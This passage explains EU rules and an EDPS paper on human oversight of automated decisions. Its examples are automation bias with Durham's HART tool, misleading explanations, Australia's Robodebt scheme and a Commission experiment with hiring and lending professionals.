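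The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, education and access to public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems that public authorities already use generally have until August 2030 to comply. The requirements might not have applied to the Polish formula at all, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

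### Assumptions about the person in charge

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers such rule-based systems too in its 2025 paper. It criticises several assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a person has the final say. Police officers in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to help decide whether a suspect could join a rehabilitation programme. The officers made the decision but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias.

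A formal human decision can be automatic in practice, but frequent agreement with the algorithm alone can't show that this happened in Durham.

The EDPS proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone, and apply safeguards to match. The organisation can then improve those safeguards without first proving why its staff agree with the system. The extra scrutiny takes some time and money even if the system turns out to be accurate, but it may prevent serious harm if staff have been approving recommendations without checking them.

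An explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing, which contradicts another assumption, that explanations help people notice mistakes. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from a machine-learning system. They chose the right treatment less often when the advice was wrong and came with an easily understood explanation. Explanations also rarely reveal that a case lies outside what the system can handle.

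Organisations may also expect reviewers to make up for a defective system. The EDPS warns that this can become a reason to skip proper testing, on the assumption that a reviewer will catch any errors. Reviewers often can't, because the remaining errors may be subtle and there may be little time to find them. The EDPS recommends stable working conditions, enough time for each review, and protection for staff who override the system.

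Time and protection are not enough if the reviewer has the wrong goal. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them demands for supposed overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking these demands, but management set targets for how many they issued, and many went out without proper review. The number of demands employees stopped would have been a poor measure of their ability to spot mistakes, because their employer rewarded them for letting demands through.

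The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a lender's staff and its AI both favour the lender, the staff have little reason to override the AI on behalf of an applicant, even if they have the time and authority to do so.
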